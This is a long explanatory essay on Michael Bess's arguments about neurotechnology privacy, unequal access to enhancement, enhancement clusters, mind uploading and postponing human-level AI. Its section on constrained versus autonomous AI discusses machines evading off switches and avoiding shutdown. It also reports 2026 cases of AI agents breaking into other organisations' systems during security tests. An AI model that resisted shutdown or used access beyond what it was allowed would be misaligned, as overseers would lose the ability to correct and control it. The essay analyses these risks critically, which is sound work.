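Colorado and California were the first American states to legislate, adding neural data in 2024 to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's rules due to take effect in July 2026. Each of these laws has gaps. Colorado generally requires consent, but its law covers only neural data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. California lets people limit the use of their neural data but excludes anything a company infers from non-neural sources, such as heart rate. Connecticut covers only central nervous system activity, so its law may not apply to a wristband that picks up nerve signals in the arm.

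Three Democratic US senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and related data, such as eye movements, and recommend rules. It would not itself create a new right to mental privacy.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader but not legally binding. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity and advises against non-medical use by children. It also covers other kinds of data that reveal mental states.

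These measures address Bess's worry about companies collecting, selling or exploiting information from the brain, and UNESCO's also addresses some of his worry about manipulation. None would do much to protect the woman whose husband wants the channel left open, because she can legally consent.

The state laws also don't address who can afford a device. Some campaigners want to tackle privacy and unequal access together. In an interview with EFF, a digital-rights group, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the human rights lawyer Jared Genser discuss how to protect mental privacy while giving people equal access to brain augmentation. UNESCO also asks governments to keep neurotechnology affordable. Bess thinks unequal access could divide society more deeply than wealth does now.

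### Unequal access

In an AlterNet excerpt from the book, Bess (2015) imagines a "basic package" of enhancements for the middle of the century. It includes better health and looks, sharper thinking, control over moods, and a direct link to machines and other people. He expects the strongest enhancements to be expensive because they need years of research and clinical trials. The rich would buy them first, earn more as a result, and spend some of the money on enhancing their children, who would do the same. Bess calls the outcome a caste system that would rest on real differences in ability instead of inherited social rank.

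He concedes that few poor people now rise to the top through talent and hard work, but says they can at least hope to. He thinks no amount of effort would be enough against enhanced rivals. He told Kuryla that this is why he was disappointed by *Gattaca*, a film in which an unmodified man matches his genetically engineered rivals through sheer determination.

The argument depends on enhancements far more powerful than any researchers have tested on the human brain so far. It is also stronger for genes than for drugs or devices. A child can inherit an edited gene but not an implant, so rich families would have to buy implants for each new generation, as they now buy private schooling. The gap could still stay large for a long time, but families could fall behind if they lost their money or catch up if they came into some.

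One common objection is that new technologies get cheaper as they spread, as mobile phones did. Pills may well follow that pattern, as modafinil became much cheaper once its patent protection ended, but implants may not. Surgeons have fitted cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, since the 1980s, yet in the United States the device and the operation still cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ruhl adds that some enhancements may work only if people start them young, so a later fall in price would come too late for people who were already adults.

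A more hopeful objection is that enhancement may most help people with the weakest abilities. In a small study of healthy volunteers, Mehta and colleagues (2000) found that methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, improved working memory most in those who started with the weakest. There were hints of the same pattern in the small 2024 study of hippocampal stimulation. If this holds for later enhancements, wide use of the same device would narrow the gap between people, as long as those with the weakest memories could afford it.

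Bess doubts that a complete ban would work, so he thinks governments must make the most effective enhancements available to everyone. Some countries might pay for this through taxes, as northern European countries do with health care, and others through private insurance or a mixture of subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans. Illing (2016), in *Genetically engineered humans will arrive sooner than you think*, quotes him saying that Americans will have to "in a sense, become Sweden". Bess admits that universal access would be far harder to achieve worldwide. If ruling groups refuse to provide it, he expects "blood in the streets", with riots and perhaps revolution.

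In *Article Review*, a student paper on a 2008 article by Bess, Randazzo complains that the article doesn't explain how society would pay for all this. The book excerpt names ways to raise the money but doesn't estimate how much a country would need. If a package cost $5,000 a year, providing it to 260 million American adults would cost $1.3 trillion a year. Whether that would be worth the money depends partly on how much of the package's benefit disappears once everyone has it.

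### A rising standard of normal

Bess expects enhancements to keep raising the standard of normal performance, so that people must upgrade repeatedly to keep up. He calls the successive versions "Humans 95, Humans XP", after releases of Microsoft Windows.

His fullest illustration, in the AlterNet excerpt, is a job interview in 2058. Cathy, who is 24, has refused all major enhancements. Her rival Gillian has a package that many middle-class families use. Gillian can run seven laboratory experiments at once to Cathy's two, concentrates for eight hours with only a short lunch break, and controls the laboratory's robots through a brain-machine interface. Bess implies that Gillian gets the job. But she is also 38, with experience at two companies and strong references, whereas Cathy has just left college and has a cold on the day. An employer might well choose Gillian even without the implant.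 Because Gillian's package is common, the story is about the pressure on people who refuse enhancement rather than its price.

An example shows how that pressure works. Four technicians compete for a senior post that pays an extra $20,000 a year and goes to whoever processes the most samples. For $5,000 a year, each can buy a boost that adds 25 samples a day.

| Technician | Samples a day, no boosts | Samples a day, all boosted | Rank in both cases |
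|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 90 | 115 | 1 |
| Chen | 80 | 105 | 2 |
| Bruno | 70 | 95 | 3 |
| Amal | 60 | 85 | 4 |

If Bruno alone buys the boost, he reaches 95, overtakes Dora and comes out $15,000 ahead. Chen can make the same calculation. If everyone except Dora buys it, she falls to third, so she has to pay $5,000 to keep a post she would have won anyway. If all four buy it, they spend $20,000 between them and Dora is still first. When a better boost comes out next year, they face the same choice.

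The competitive benefit has cancelled out, but the laboratory now processes 400 samples a day instead of 300, and patients get their results sooner. For society as a whole, the boost is worth its cost if each extra daily sample is worth more than $200 a year to somebody. The technicians may see none of that money, depending on how their employer shares it. Health benefits don't cancel out either. If the boost prevents colds, Amal gains just as much when Dora avoids them too. Some benefits are partly competitive and partly not. Cathy's headache hurts no matter how Gillian feels, but it counts against her in the interview only because Gillian is well.

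The economist Fred Hirsch called things whose value depends on how much other people have "positional goods". Bess is most persuasive about enhancements that people buy mainly for their positional value, and much less persuasive about those that make everybody healthier or their work more useful. An enhancement that helped the weakest most would also have a different effect from the one in the table. If it gave Amal 30 extra samples a day and Dora only five, the gap between them would shrink from 30 samples to five.

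The quality-of-life test Bess recommends is sensible for somebody buying a device to enjoy music, but Dora could lose her job if she follows it. As Bess recognises, opting out will be harder when everyone else is upgrading. The earlier *Ethics of Human Enhancement* (Allhoff and Lin, 2009) lists 25 questions, including whether anyone could ever have a duty to enhance themselves. Dora has no such duty, but she will probably buy the boost anyway. Bess mentions a quota requiring employers to hire some unmodified people, which would relieve the pressure, but he doesn't explain how it would work.

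Bess also told Kuryla that over about fifty years machines would take over most of the useful work in society, and that without a new way of sharing the wealth, billions of people would be unemployed. By 2058, then, the laboratory might need neither Cathy nor Gillian. Competition for the remaining jobs could be even fiercer, but if people no longer needed jobs to live on, they would have much less reason to keep buying upgrades.

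### Bioenhancement clusters

Bess also expects people to identify strongly with their enhancements and gather with others who have made similar choices. He calls these groups bioenhancement clusters and fears they could lead to prejudice, rivalry and open conflict. Ruhl imagines people specialising so heavily that the best tennis players and the best flautists have little in common. In an op-ed in *A Historian's Take on the Future*, Bess (2015) asks whether humanity might eventually split into several species.

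In the AlterNet excerpt, Bess describes the people who refuse enhancement as one such group. He says they might form separate communities with their own schools and businesses, as the Amish have done. He adds that germs might adapt to the stronger immune systems of enhanced people and become dangerous to everyone else, and that some refusers might then have to live under plastic domes. This scenario is much more speculative than the rest of his argument. The Amish comparison suggests a milder outcome than the conflict he fears, since the Amish live peacefully among neighbours who use far more technology.

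Cochlear implants have already divided the deaf community. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the government's decision to approve them for children. Many deaf people saw the implants as a threat to sign language and the culture built around it. In 2000 the association took a more accepting position. The bitterness of the dispute supports Bess, but the community had formed around a language long before the implant existed, and the hostility later eased.

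Constant upgrades might also work against clusters. People who replace their enhancements every few years may not build an identity around any one of them, just as few people identified as Windows XP users. Clusters would be more likely to last if switching were difficult, for instance because it required another operation. Shared thoughts could also make switching difficult. If people could connect their brains only with others who had a compatible device, each brand might become something like a language, and leaving it would mean losing their closest form of contact with friends. Separate species are much less likely, because they would require inherited changes and groups that did not have children with each other for many generations.

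Universal access would do much to narrow the gap between rich and poor, but much less to reduce the other divisions. In the example, free boosts would save the technicians $20,000 but leave their ranks unchanged, and taxpayers would pay for each round of upgrades. Cathy would be no better off, since she turned down the enhancements for reasons other than price. Clusters might even multiply, because Bess wants governments to offer everyone a variety of enhancements, and people with more options can sort themselves into more groups.

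## Merging with AI and the case for postponing it

The members of Bess's clusters would still think with human brains, whatever devices they attached. Some writers hope people will go further and merge with AI, but they use "merge" to mean several different things. A person might use AI through a brain-machine interface, with the AI running on a computer elsewhere and the brain left as it was. Surgeons might replace parts of the brain with electronics. Or someone might try mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a machine.

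Bess expects people to use AI through interfaces such as the skullcap he imagines for 2050 or later. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) credit him with naming the "Jetsons Fallacy", the mistake of picturing a future full of clever machines in which human brains stay the same. He writes admiringly of Berger's plan to replace a damaged hippocampus, but he fears a mind so enlarged that its owner is no longer recognisably human. According to Messerly, Bess argues that people who changed themselves so radically would end their own existence and begin that of a new kind of being. He thinks uploading is "spectacularly implausible".

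The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of merging. He expects a "singularity", the point when AI far surpasses human intelligence, and hopes it will end ageing, disease and poverty for people who have merged with machines. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess objects that exponential trends always end, as a nuclear chain reaction stops once it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. But a chain reaction stops only after the bomb has exploded, so the objection doesn't show that progress will end before anyone can merge with a machine.

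### Copying a brain

In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, Bess begins with the difficulty of reading a brain in enough detail. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 7,000 connections, and he puts the total at 100 to 500 trillion connections. When he wrote, the best devices could follow several dozen single neurons at once. To make sense of even a complete recording, researchers would need a full model of how the brain's parts work together. Bess says people know too little even to judge how far away any of this is, though he doesn't call it impossible.

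The 10,000-electrode implants that GESDA forecasts would still have only one electrode for every ten million neurons. But these figures apply to recording from a living brain, which uploading a mind might not require.

Bess argues that even if somebody solved the problem, a recording of one moment wouldn't be a person, any more than a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth is a symphony. People become who they are over years, by interacting with their bodies, their surroundings and each other. A scanner would therefore have to record a brain for much of a lifetime, perhaps through an implant fitted in childhood.

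This is a good objection to copying a moment of brain activity, but uploaders mostly plan to copy the brain's structure. Hauskeller (2012), who is sceptical of uploading, describes the usual proposal in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* as scanning the structure of a brain and building a software model that behaves in the same way. Structure is the more sensible target because it lasts. Deep anaesthesia changes a patient's brain activity drastically, yet she wakes up with her memories, her French and her feelings about her relatives. Something that lasted through the operation must have stored them, and neuroscientists think it is largely the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons. A scan of those connections would be more like a photograph of the score than a millisecond of the symphony. Her years with her family would already have left traces in her brain, so nobody would need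 to have recorded those years as they happened.

Turner and Schneider quote the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who agrees with Bess that experience "is essentially something that takes place over time". But a working upload would also exist over time, with a past it remembered and a future. Nobody knows how fine the scan would have to be, or whether the resulting model would be conscious. Hauskeller thinks philosophy alone can't decide that, and that somebody would have to build one to find out.

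Hauskeller also raises a problem that Bess barely discusses: a perfect copy of a mind might be a second mind. Similarly, two people absorbed in the same page of *Ulysses* might have identical thoughts for a moment, but they would still be two people. Bess imagines someone who sees a bus about to hit her and sends her consciousness over the web to a spare body at home, and he grants that this would be an advantage. But sending a copy would leave the original woman in the path of the bus, even though a woman with her memories would wake up at home.

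### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Bess's remaining argument is that human consciousness depends on a human body and a human society. A machine that received a human mind would therefore need hormones, pain, hunger and lapses of memory, as well as parents, friends, enemies and unfair treatment. Without these it might be conscious, but not in a recognisably human way. If it had them, it would be one more humanlike person in a sturdier body, and Bess asks what the point of that would be. He thinks the enthusiasts could get the new powers they want only by ceasing to be themselves.

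In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) had already described a procedure that avoids much of this difficulty. He imagines a patient lying awake while a robot surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that simulates it. The surgeon connects the program to the surrounding brain and gives the patient a button that switches between the simulation and the real neurons. Once she is satisfied that she can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. A brain of 100 billion neurons contains a billion such clumps, so at one a second the operation would take almost 32 years. By the end, a computer does all the patient's thinking, though she has never lost her train of thought. The surgeon then installs the computer in a new body.

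Suppose she stops before that last step and goes home to her husband. Her brain is now a machine, but she still has the rest of her body, including her stomach and hormones. She meets both of Bess's conditions, so the need for a body and a society is no argument against a machine brain as such.

Bess also conflates what it takes to become a human self with what it takes to remain one. A child probably couldn't grow into a recognisable person without bodily sensation and people to care for them. But an adult who loses the feeling in most of her body, or spends years alone, is still the person she was.

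The button in Moravec's operation tests only whether the patient reports a difference. If the simulation sends exactly the same signals as the neurons did, she will say she feels fine whether or not she still feels anything. Kurzweil's version, which Hauskeller recounts, is about a man called Jack who replaces his hearing, then his vision and memory, and eventually his whole brain. Since Jack seems to stay the same person after each replacement, Kurzweil concludes that he is still Jack at the end. That doesn't follow, because the replacements could together make him a different person even if no single one does, just as a man can go bald even though losing a single hair never makes him bald.

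Bess has a stronger argument about what would happen afterwards, and Moravec's own predictions support it. Once her mind is in a computer, the patient can make it run a thousand times faster, so that a ten-minute chat with her husband would seem to last a week. She can copy herself, and exchange memories and skills with other people, until "the very concept of you will become fuzzy" and communal minds replace separate ones. Moravec looks forward to this, but Bess thinks that nobody who had wanted it would still exist to enjoy it.

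### Whether the buyer would survive

The philosophers Turner and Schneider ask the same question about a customer in 2045. A clinic offers her "Merge", a series of enhancements that gradually transfers all her mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether she should buy it depends on what she is. If she is her brain, Merge will kill her. If she is an immaterial soul, she needs some reason to think the soul will move to the cloud too. If she is her memories and character, she may survive as long as they are transferred, but if two copies were made, both would seem to be her. And if the self is an illusion, as some Buddhists hold, she has no self to lose and can decide on other grounds.

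Turner and Schneider don't expect philosophers to settle this soon. They want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They also advise people to add AI components alongside healthy brain tissue instead of replacing it. This advice doesn't depend on knowing which theory is right. If a customer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she is her brain, replacing it would mean accepting at least a one-in-four risk of death.

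They are less persuasive when they reject the idea that the mind is software. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds act in the world and exist through time. But a program running on a computer also exists in time, and it can move a robot's arm. Supporters of uploading also don't have to believe that a person is lines of code. Moravec, for example, identifies himself with a pattern and a process.

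Turner and Schneider also warn that a copy in the cloud might be conscious but not be the same person as the customer. Schneider proposes a test for consciousness in which doctors put chips into brain regions that produce it and ask patients whether any of their experience has gone missing. The test could expose a poor chip, but if a chip reproduced the tissue's output exactly, the test would have the same problem as Moravec's button, because the patient would give the same answers whether or not any experience had been lost.

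Their worry about whether the result of a merger would be the same individual fills a gap in Bess's account, since he mostly asks whether it would still be human. If a procedure killed the customer and replaced her with an ordinary, likeable human being, the replacement could have everything Bess requires of a human self.

### Constrained or beyond control

Bess would also postpone human-level AI. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he imagines a robot that thinks and wants as people do. It works out how to improve itself, rebuilds itself and repeats the process. Each round is faster because the robot is cleverer, and within weeks it is unrecognisable.

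Bess argues that AI designers face a dilemma. They can build a machine with rigid constraints, which they can control but which will be of limited use, or an autonomous one, which will be far more useful but will find ways around off switches, built-in morality and rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He reasons that intelligence is partly the ability to find new ways of getting what one wants. He concludes that nobody should create such beings until they are "completely certain" that they would do no harm.

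Nobody could ever meet that condition. It requires people to be certain beforehand, but Bess says in the same appendix that they will have no way of knowing what these beings are like until they have created them. That would make the postponement a permanent ban.

The dilemma also treats autonomy as all or nothing. A hospital may let a junior doctor decide how to treat a chest infection but not whether to operate. An AI system can likewise choose its methods without choosing its goals, and it can have considerable freedom over both while its owners keep the power to stop it. Bess assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to escape. Intelligence would help it escape, but whether it wanted to would depend on how people had built and trained it. Still, Bess's worry doesn't require a machine that wants to rebel. Most tasks are easier to finish if nobody can interrupt, so even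 a machine with a mundane goal might have a reason to avoid being switched off.

The AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are evidence against the first half of the dilemma. They write much of the software at the companies that make them, and those companies can still restrict, stop and retrain them, so a machine can evidently be very useful without being fully autonomous. But the agents also give Bess some support, because they show that developers can lose control, at least for a while, of machines much less autonomous than the ones he feared. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic assessed its own cases in September and found that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, without trying to hide what they were doing. The models had not redesigned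 themselves or chosen new purposes.

### AI in *Planet in Peril*

Bess returned to AI in *Planet in Peril* (2022), which ranks it with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as a danger to the whole planet. In the book's *Introduction*, he writes that AI poses no existential danger yet and that the worst it will probably do in the next decade or two is take people's jobs. He expects the harder problem in three to five decades, when general-purpose machines can plan, learn, adapt and cooperate or compete with each other. He argues that people have always been harder to control than objects or animals because they "talk back, deceive you, go their own way", and he thinks advanced machines will present the same difficulty.

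Bess's timetable already looks too slow. Four years later, AI agents were planning and carrying out long projects, sometimes in large teams, and the break-ins were a kind of harm he had not expected so early.

In other ways his position has become more flexible. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Bess expects that machines will need to be able to refuse some human commands, which raises the question of who is in charge. *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (2022) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for "humble AI". Russell would give a machine the single broad goal of satisfying human preferences but ensure that it was always uncertain what they were. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a person who tries to switch it off probably has information about human preferences that the machine lacks. Bess writes that this would return ultimate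 control to people. In the earlier appendix, he had expected any truly intelligent machine to defeat any safeguards its makers devised. If Russell's design can work, it offers a way out of the dilemma and weakens the case for indefinite postponement.

For the near term, *Do It Now* (Bess, 2022) recommends preparing for chronic mass unemployment. According to *Scared Yet?*, Chapter 16's review of *Planet in Peril*, Bess finished the book more optimistic than he began it. Vanderbilt University says he studies the ethics of AI as the race to build it "outpaces regulation".

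### Moderate and extreme enhancement

Bess would allow moderate human enhancement, with care, and postpone extreme enhancement. Messerly explains that Bess distinguishes three levels of enhancement. Low-level changes increase abilities people already have, mid-level changes exceed today's abilities but leave a person recognisably human, and high-level changes would produce someone whom others would call transhuman or posthuman. Bess rejects a complete ban because people would turn to a black market or to more permissive countries. He wants governments to hold back the more radical changes because nobody knows how posthumans would treat everyone else, and because their arrival might tear society apart. Governments would then relax the limits gradually as society adapts.

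He thinks such restraint is possible because technologies don't develop by themselves. In *Planet in Peril*, he calls Kurzweil's belief in an inevitable future a fallacy and cites air travel as a counterexample. Engineers built supersonic airliners, but today's big jets fly no faster than those of the 1960s, because airlines and passengers preferred cheap seats. The example shows that people can leave a technology unused when it costs too much, but not that they will give up a profitable one, and Bess himself expects enhancement to bring companies major profits.

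The line between moderate and extreme is also vague. According to a bookseller's description, a book by Agar makes a similar case for moderate enhancement and adds the worry that radical enhancement could create "post-persons" entitled to more protection than ordinary people. Gillian, the job candidate who runs seven experiments at once, would probably count as moderate, but it is harder to say whether a successor who ran 50 would. Bess expects each upgrade to change what people consider normal, so their idea of a recognisable human would probably change too. A series of moderate upgrades could then add up to a change he would have forbidden if it were made all at once. Since he wants to relax the limits as people adapt, his policy controls how fast people change more than what they eventually become.

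A vague line can still be useful if officials have something definite to measure. No driver becomes dangerous at exactly 71 miles an hour, but police can measure speed. Regulators of brain devices could ask whether surgeons can reverse a procedure and whether it destroys healthy tissue. Those tests would hold back Merge and Moravec's operation but not most interfaces. Regulators would need other tests to catch a removable device that changed its owner beyond recognition.

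Rivals may not agree to wait. Bess writes in *Planet in Peril* that each side in a technological race believes it will lose if it slows down. In a magazine summary of the book, also titled *Planet in Peril*, he answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites in the 1980s, even though they were bitter enemies. In the interview, Bess told Kuryla that technology is like a river, which people can direct but not stop. Kuryla also mentioned the book's example of the 1987 Montreal agreement to protect the ozone layer.

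Neither precedent fits very well. Continuing to make ozone-damaging chemicals gave a country little military advantage, but enhanced soldiers or scientists might give it a great deal. Bess points out that nuclear weapons are relatively easy to find because they need rare materials and large plants and leave radioactive traces. He expects advanced AI to be much easier to hide. Brain enhancement probably falls in between. A government could operate on 50 soldiers in secret, but enhancing millions of workers would take thousands of surgeons, and other countries would notice. A treaty might therefore slow mass enhancement without stopping small military programmes. *Make Way for the Superhumans* (2016), a Times review of the British edition, considered it far more likely that humanity would muddle through than that the book would prevent the future it describes.

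Messerly objects that waiting is dangerous too. He thinks humanity will almost certainly die out without radical enhancement, so even a huge gamble is worth taking. That would follow if extinction were nearly certain and enhancement made it less likely, but his review doesn't establish either point. In *Planet in Peril*, Bess describes a gamble that pays a million dollars if you win and kills you and your family if you lose. Most people would refuse it at odds of one in 20. They might accept if they expected to die anyway, so the disagreement between Bess and Messerly depends largely on how bad they think humanity's prospects already are.

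Elon Musk's case for Neuralink creates a different difficulty for Bess. In a 2017 remark quoted by Turner and Schneider, Musk said people could avoid being outmoded by AI through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". Moravec had given the same reason in 1986 for transferring minds to computers. Bess agrees that machines will take over most useful work. His answer was consistent as long as society postponed both human-level AI and extreme enhancement, because nobody would then need extreme enhancement to compete with AI. But AI companies have pressed ahead, so under his policy people would now postpone extreme enhancement while machines keep improving.

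Merging might not help them much, though. An interface could let a worker send instructions faster, but she would still have to understand the problem at the speed of a human brain. If the AI did 95% of the job and she did the rest, her employer might soon prefer to use the AI alone. To keep up, she would have to replace more and more of her brain with electronics, and if Turner and Schneider's worry is right, she might not survive the process. Merging would probably also come too late, since GESDA forecasts that cognitive enhancement is decades away. Workers who lose their jobs to AI before then will need the new way of sharing wealth that Bess recommended to Kuryla.
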